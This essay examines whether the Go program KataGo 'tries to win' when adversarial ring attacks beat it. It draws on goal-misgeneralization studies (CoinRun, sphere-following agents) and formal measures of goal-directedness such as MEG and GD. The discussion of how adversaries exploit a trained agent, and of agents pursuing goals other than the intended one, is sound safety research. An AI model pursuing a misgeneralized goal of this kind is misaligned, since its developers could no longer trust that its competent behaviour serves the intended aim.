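Extra search corrects KataGo's estimates at least some of the time. When it did so in positions from which KataGo had lost, KataGo usually switched to a winning move, as one would expect from a program trying to win.

Instead of trying to win, KataGo might be trying to hold as much of the board as possible, or to keep as many stones as possible. Neither goal would explain the blunder, because a player with either one should also save the ring. Whichever of the three goals KataGo has, it must have misjudged the ring's safety, so we can learn a lot about its judgment from the lost games but not much about which goal it pursues.

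There is a simple argument that KataGo with search can misjudge rings and still be trying to win. Its code maximises an estimate that is mostly about winning. It still does this when there is a ring on the board, but the estimate is wrong. The argument holds whether KataGo misjudges one ring or all of them.

This is also the argument's weakness. The same search code attached to a network with random weights would also choose moves by their estimated chance of winning. Few people would say that program was trying to win, because its estimates would have nothing to do with winning. To count as trying to win, a program also needs estimates that are right often enough for its choices to depend on what actually wins.

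### Failures of capability and failures of goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction between agents that lose their abilities in new situations and agents that keep their abilities but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization. If the agent had got stuck or run into obstacles, that would have been a failure of capability.

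*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible.

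The runner in You Shall Not Pass resembles the agent with the inverted view. It falls over in front of an opponent that is lying down, and falling over does not competently achieve anything. Yet it runs to the line almost every time when it cannot see that opponent. This is a failure of capability, because the runner loses control of its body when it receives certain inputs.

KataGo is harder to classify because its play in a ring game looks competent until the end. A ring game could in principle resemble CoinRun, with KataGo skilfully pursuing some substitute for winning. KataGo's high estimate of its chances of winning doesn't rule this out. The CoinRun agent was trained with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, and the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. An observer who looked only at the critic might have concluded that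 the agent was trying to get the coin and was mistaken about where it was.

The agents' behavior once the facts are obvious is more informative. The CoinRun agent ran past a visible coin. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances drops sharply once its search reaches the capture, because the search then applies the rules of the game instead of relying on the network's prediction. KataGo is therefore wrong about what will happen to the ring, but it correctly counts the capture as bad once the search finds it.

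*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests a related test for agents that plan. If an agent fails because it predicts consequences badly, better predictions should help. If it has the wrong goal, better predictions could make its behaviour worse, because it would pursue that goal more effectively. KataGo loses fewer ring games when it searches more deeply, which fits a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal. But deeper search also makes KataGo harder for the adversary to predict, which weakens this evidence a little.

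The exact definitions make the classification less clear, because whether KataGo counts as capable depends on how broadly the task is defined. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well much faster than they could train one from scratch. Tseng and colleagues could usually teach KataGo to beat a particular ring adversary, and all nine rounds of training took less than 2 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. By this definition, KataGo was already capable of defending against the attacks it learned to beat. But new ring attacks still beat it, so it was not capable of defending against ring attacks in general.

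A goal failure also requires the agent to be pursuing a different goal. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the agent performs almost perfectly in the new situation, such as following its partner. Nobody has identified such a task for KataGo in ring games.

The two agents' responses to retraining also suggest a difference between them. The CoinRun agent went for the coin much more often once the researchers placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. It could already run anywhere in the level and only had to learn what to run to. Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play 18 per cent of its games against ring adversaries, but it still didn't learn to handle new kinds of ring, as one would expect if it lacked an ability. The results may also differ because Go is far more complicated than CoinRun, and because the new adversaries had searched for the worst remaining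 cases, while the coins appeared at random.

### When "trying to win" is only a summary

The argument from search code explains little about the network, which supplies the candidate moves and evaluates nearly every position that the search reaches. A sceptic can accept that the code maximises an estimate and still say that the estimate comes from a set of shortcuts that usually predict who will win.

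*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. The first takes the rules as an input, works through every possible continuation, and picks the best move. The second looks up each position in a table. They make identical moves, so no ordinary game can tell them apart. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making rows and loses to anyone who understands the change. According to the post, this is why the first program seems to be trying to win and the second does not. Saying that an agent has a goal is partly a prediction about what it will do in new circumstances.

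KataGo falls somewhere between these programs. Its search follows the rules exactly but covers only a tiny part of the game, and the rest depends on what the network learned in training. If someone reversed the aim of Go, the search could score finished games correctly under the new aim. But the value head would still predict the results of games in which both sides played for the old aim, so its estimates would be little use until the search got near the end of the game.

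KataGo's normal training includes smaller rule changes. The network receives komi, the extra points for White, and the version of the ko rule as inputs, and both varied during self-play. It therefore had a chance to learn that the same stones can be winning under one setting and losing under another. It had not learned this for superko in the positions behind the gift attack, so it resembled the lookup table there.

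Several other facts support the sceptic. KataGo's weaknesses include early passes and badly timed gifts as well as rings, and Tseng and colleagues found that retraining mostly fixed the versions it covered. An early KataGo network sometimes survived the ring attack, apparently because it had a habit of defending too often rather than because it recognised the threat. Some of KataGo's other right moves may also come from habits.

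The sceptic can also point out that we can predict KataGo's failures better from how it works than from its supposed goal. The same post makes this point about OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play. Anyone who knew how it was trained could guess that it had never met an opponent who stood still to become invisible, and would probably handle this badly. Similarly, someone who knew that KataGo learned from games in which large rings were almost never in danger could predict that it might not save one even when saving it is easy, whereas someone who knew only that KataGo is trying to win would expect it to save the ring.

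This argument has force, but it would also apply to people. A doctor who knows that a driver is colour-blind can predict the driver's mistakes at a traffic light better than someone who knows only where the driver is going, yet the driver is still trying to get there. To explain what an agent does by its goal, we normally also need to know what the agent can perceive and work out. The sceptic would still have to argue that the goal adds nothing to the explanation once we know this.

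If we assume that KataGo with search is trying to win, we can predict that it will abandon a habitual move when the search finds that the move loses, even in a position unlike anything in training. Nobody has shown that the assumption is comparably useful for the policy head alone, so the sceptic's description may be just as good in that case, and it assumes less.

### How much error a goal can absorb

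If we can always explain behavior by adding another false belief, we can attribute any goal to anything. We could say that a stone at the bottom of a hill is trying to reach the top and believes it is already there. So there must be some limit on how wrong an agent can be about its situation and still count as pursuing a goal.

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, as summarised in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), we are justified in attributing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Attributing a goal and a belief to the stone lets us predict only that it will stay where it is, which we already knew. Attributing the goal of winning to KataGo helps us predict its play in an enormous number of ordinary positions. Adding one false belief about rings loses few of those predictions and adds some new ones,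 such as that KataGo will neglect a closed ring but defend a similar group that does not close. If each failure needed its own false belief, each belief would help us predict nothing beyond the game that prompted it, and Dennett's justification would no longer apply.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in a 1963 essay that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. He took a reason to be a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts this with Dennett's view that a reason is the best explanation someone could give, and that several explanations may be equally good.

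KataGo meets Davidson's causal condition when it plays with search, but may not when it plays without search. With search, KataGo uses the value head's estimates to choose its move, so a false estimate of a ring can cause it to play elsewhere. Without search, KataGo chooses its move from the policy head's output and doesn't use the value head's estimate. It can then estimate a 99 per cent chance of winning and play elsewhere without the estimate causing the move. The two heads share layers, so a single misjgment inside the network may produce both outputs, but nobody has demonstrated this for rings.

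The CoinRun experiment shows that a policy and critic trained together can learn different objectives. The critic gave the highest values to places beside the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there and kept going, away from the places the critic valued most. The policy had learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "be next to the wall". KataGo's policy and value heads are connected differently, so the experiment doesn't show that KataGo has the same split, but it does show that we can't infer the policy head's objective from the value head alone.

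Davidson also argued, in later essays, that an interpreter has to treat most of someone's beliefs as true. We can attribute a false belief about rings to someone only if they have enough true beliefs about stones, captures and territory for the belief to be about rings. KataGo easily passes this test, because it judges most groups well and corrects its estimate when the search finds the capture. An agent whose estimates were wrong everywhere would fail it, as the search code with random weights does.

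Neither philosopher says how many errors an agent can make before it no longer counts as having the goal. But the claim that KataGo wanted to win and believed something false becomes untestable if it is repeated after each new kind of defeat without other evidence. Their accounts suggest three conditions that would prevent this. The false belief should show up somewhere besides the losing move, it should cover cases that nobody has tried yet, and correcting it should change what KataGo does. The ring error meets all three conditions when KataGo searches.

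### How well does winning predict the moves?

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a formula. To measure how far a player is directed at a utility function $U$, such as winning, they imagine other players that pursue $U$ with every possible level of skill. At each level, the imagined player is as random as it can be while achieving a given average result. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best-fitting of these players predicts the real player's moves than random guessing does:

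$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the real player, $\Pi_U$ is the set of imagined players, $a_t$ is the move chosen in position $s_t$, and $n_t$ is the number of moves available.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting imagined mouse does the same, and MEG is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx 0.19$. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

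The formula gives KataGo the same score for winning, 0.69, whether it always saves the ring or always plays elsewhere. The imagined players include some that are trying to lose, and one of them perfectly predicts that KataGo will play elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention the option of making the score negative whenever a player does worse than random, which would give KataGo $-0.69$ for always playing elsewhere.

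The result is different in a more realistic position. Suppose KataGo has 200 legal moves, of which 3 save the ring and 197 lose, and it always picks the same losing move. An imagined player that is trying to lose chooses evenly among the 197 losing moves, so it predicts KataGo's move hardly better than chance, with a score of $\log(200/197) \approx 0.015$. If KataGo had always picked one of the saving moves, the score would have been $\log(200/3) \approx 4.2$. The blunder is therefore almost no evidence that KataGo is trying either to win or to lose.

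Many of KataGo's other moves in a ring game may also be weak evidence that it is trying to win. While it has an overwhelming lead, a large number of moves may keep the game won, and after the trap closes, every move loses. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world. When they enlarged the target area so that more ways of moving reached it, even a perfect player scored lower on their measure of trying to reach it, because doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

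MEG would therefore probably give KataGo a high score for trying to win in close games against strong opponents and a low one in games against the adversary, although KataGo's weights and code are the same in both. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The score describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured, so a low score does not prove that the goal is absent. The formula also does not account for false beliefs. It compares the imagined players on the results their moves actually produce, so a player that is trying hard to win but has misread the position will look aimless.

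A different utility function, such as "reach positions that KataGo's network rates as won", would predict the ring losses much better, but it comes close to defining KataGo's goal as whatever KataGo does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any player with a fixed response to each position can look perfectly goal-directed if the utility function can depend on the player's own actions.

### How well does KataGo use what it can do?

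Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in a way that allows for limited ability. They compare an agent's results with the best results that anyone with the same abilities could get. Their definition is general enough to apply to a Go program:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{random}}}.$$

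Here $r$ is the agent's average result, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of a player that acts at random, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average that any player with the agent's capabilities could reach. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than random play. An agent can do a task badly and still score 1 if its capabilities don't allow it to do better.

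KataGo with 4,096 visits won 2.7 per cent of its games against the cyclic adversary. If a random player would win none, that score depends almost entirely on what KataGo was capable of.

| Assumed capability | Best possible win rate | GD |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rings as a competent amateur does | About 100% | About 0.03 |
| Misjudges rings as KataGo does | About 2.7% | About 1 |

Everitt and colleagues measure capabilities separately, on smaller tasks that make up the larger one, to avoid simply choosing the answer. In Go, the natural smaller task is judging whether a ring is safe. The edited positions tested roughly this, and KataGo's network failed. This supports the second row, where KataGo does about as well as its judgment allows. Substituting Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, which counts what an agent could quickly learn, would reverse this conclusion, because the best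 possible win rate against this adversary would be high and KataGo's score would be close to zero. However, this would combine two definitions written for different purposes.

The runner scores lower than KataGo. It wins 14 per cent of games against its adversary when it can see the adversary and 99 per cent when it cannot. If the masked runner shows what the runner can do, its score is about $0.14/0.99 \approx 0.14$, again assuming that a random runner never wins. On that measure, the runner is able to cross the line but mostly fails to do so. However, the researchers did the masking, and the runner may have no way to ignore what it sees. In that case, its score would be much higher.

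This definition matches the ordinary idea of trying more closely than MEG does, because it doesn't count ignorance as lack of effort. Its weakness is that someone must decide where ability ends and effort begins. That is fairly easy for KataGo, because users set how much it searches and it doesn't choose to hold back. The boundary would be much less clear for a network that has some information about a ring in its early layers but fails to use it in later ones.

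### Being bad at a goal

*Focus* (adamShimi, 2020) argues against treating success as a sign of goal-directedness. AlphaGo would lose consistently to AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say that AlphaGo had stopped trying to win. A weak Go player can be just as intent on winning as a strong one. The post also accepts that there may be a minimum level of skill below which it is unclear whether a player is trying to win at all.

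The post proposes to measure a player's "focus" on a goal by comparing the player with all those that reinforcement learning could produce by rewarding only that goal, including badly trained ones. The closer the player is to any one of them, the greater its focus.

KataGo would score very highly on this measure, apart from its small preference for points, because it is a product of such training. So would the runner. But this result is not very informative, because any mistake that training leaves behind, however basic, would count as consistent with full focus. adamShimi noticed a version of this problem. If the comparison includes untrained players, every possible player has maximum focus, so the measure needs to require some minimum amount of training.

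Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected in a comment that a minimum can also be too demanding. Suppose someone who likes sweet food tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. Players who had already experienced every situation would have known to avoid the fruit, so if the comparison includes only them, this person would seem not to want sweet food. In Go, a player who had experienced every position would be extraordinarily strong, and almost everyone else would seem to lack focus.

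The first time KataGo loses a ring-shaped group of stones, its mistake is like that of a person who eats a bitter fruit expecting it to taste good. A person would stop eating the fruit long before the thousandth time, but KataGo can't learn from its losses because its weights are frozen between games. Repeating the mistake is therefore not evidence that it is indifferent to losing.

Another commenter on the post separated skill from effort in agents that plan by searching. Skill is how well the agent judges which positions are promising, and effort is how much it searches, so an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. When a ring is on the board, KataGo at ten million visits is an extreme case of high effort with low skill.

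### Whether there is a fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that a score measures how well a particular model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of that model. They accept that such scores may still be useful.

One of their arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player might want to win the match, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time, and the same play may fit all three. KataGo seems to be an example, since its behaviour alone would hardly show whether its goal is to win or to win by a lot. But the question has an exact answer for KataGo's search, because Wu wrote a formula for how much each matters. The argument is stronger against claims about the network, which has no such formula.

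They also describe cases in which trying and not trying look the same. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether it is moving at random or trying to reach the black hole. Much of a ring game is like this for KataGo, because at first so many moves keep its lead and later no move can rescue it. Only a few positions in each game give any evidence of whether KataGo is trying to win, and it judges those positions worst.

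A third argument concerns other agents. MEG treats the world around an agent as fixed, but in most real situations other agents respond to what it does, and modelling those responses quickly becomes too complex to compute. This is less of a problem here than usual because the adversary's network and KataGo's are both frozen during a test match, so either one can be treated as part of the other's environment.

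Rajcic and Søgaard are also doubtful about looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many ways for such a test to work. The experiment was narrow because the classifier saw only raw weights. Studies of Go networks usually examine activations on particular positions, and changing a single channel in Leela Zero was enough to alter how it played ladders. So the classifier's failure is weak evidence that nobody could find out how KataGo's network chooses between saving a ring and playing elsewhere.

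Even if "trying to win" is only a way of modelling KataGo, the dispute about KataGo is still substantive, because a rival model based on habits makes different predictions in some positions.

### What would separate the two readings

Some of the relevant observations already exist, but most of them concern KataGo with search.

| Observation | Expected if KataGo is trying to win but misjudges rings | Expected if its moves are only habits | Result |
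|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds that the usual move loses | It changes its move | It keeps the usual move | It usually changed its move |
| The ring is broken without changing the best move | Its estimate improves | No clear prediction | Its estimate improved |
| The rules change which move is best | Its estimate changes | Its estimate stays the same | It stayed the same in the gift positions |
| Researchers correct the network's internal judgment of a ring, without search | The policy head recommends saving it | The policy head's move may not change | Not tested |
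| Komi changes whether a risk is necessary | It takes the risk only when behind | It makes the same move either way | Not tested with rings |

The result in the first row nearly settles the question for the search, though the code almost guarantees that result. The third row supports the habits explanation, but it concerns only the network and a rule that rarely matters. A fuller test would reverse the aim of the game, as in noughts and crosses, without retraining the network. But a poor result would be hard to interpret, because a network can pursue one goal well without being able to switch to another.

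Correcting the network's judgment of a ring would be more useful. Researchers could take a position where a closed ring is in danger and the best move is to save it, then copy in activations from a broken ring until they found a change that made the value head's estimate reflect the danger. If the same change made the policy head favour saving the ring, the network's moves would depend on its judgment of who is winning, at least in that position. If the value head's output changed and the policy head's did not, the two would be inconsistent, as the policy and critic were in CoinRun.

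The komi experiment would need no changes inside the network. Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games choose simple moves when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing. A researcher could take a position with one safe move and one risky move and change only komi, the extra points White receives, so that the safe move wins at one setting and only the risky move has a chance at another. A policy head that responded only to shapes would choose the same move both times. If it instead switched correctly in unfamiliar positions, it would be responding to what it takes to win. The researcher could then repeat the test with a ring on the board to see whether the misjudgment alone explains the policy head's choice.
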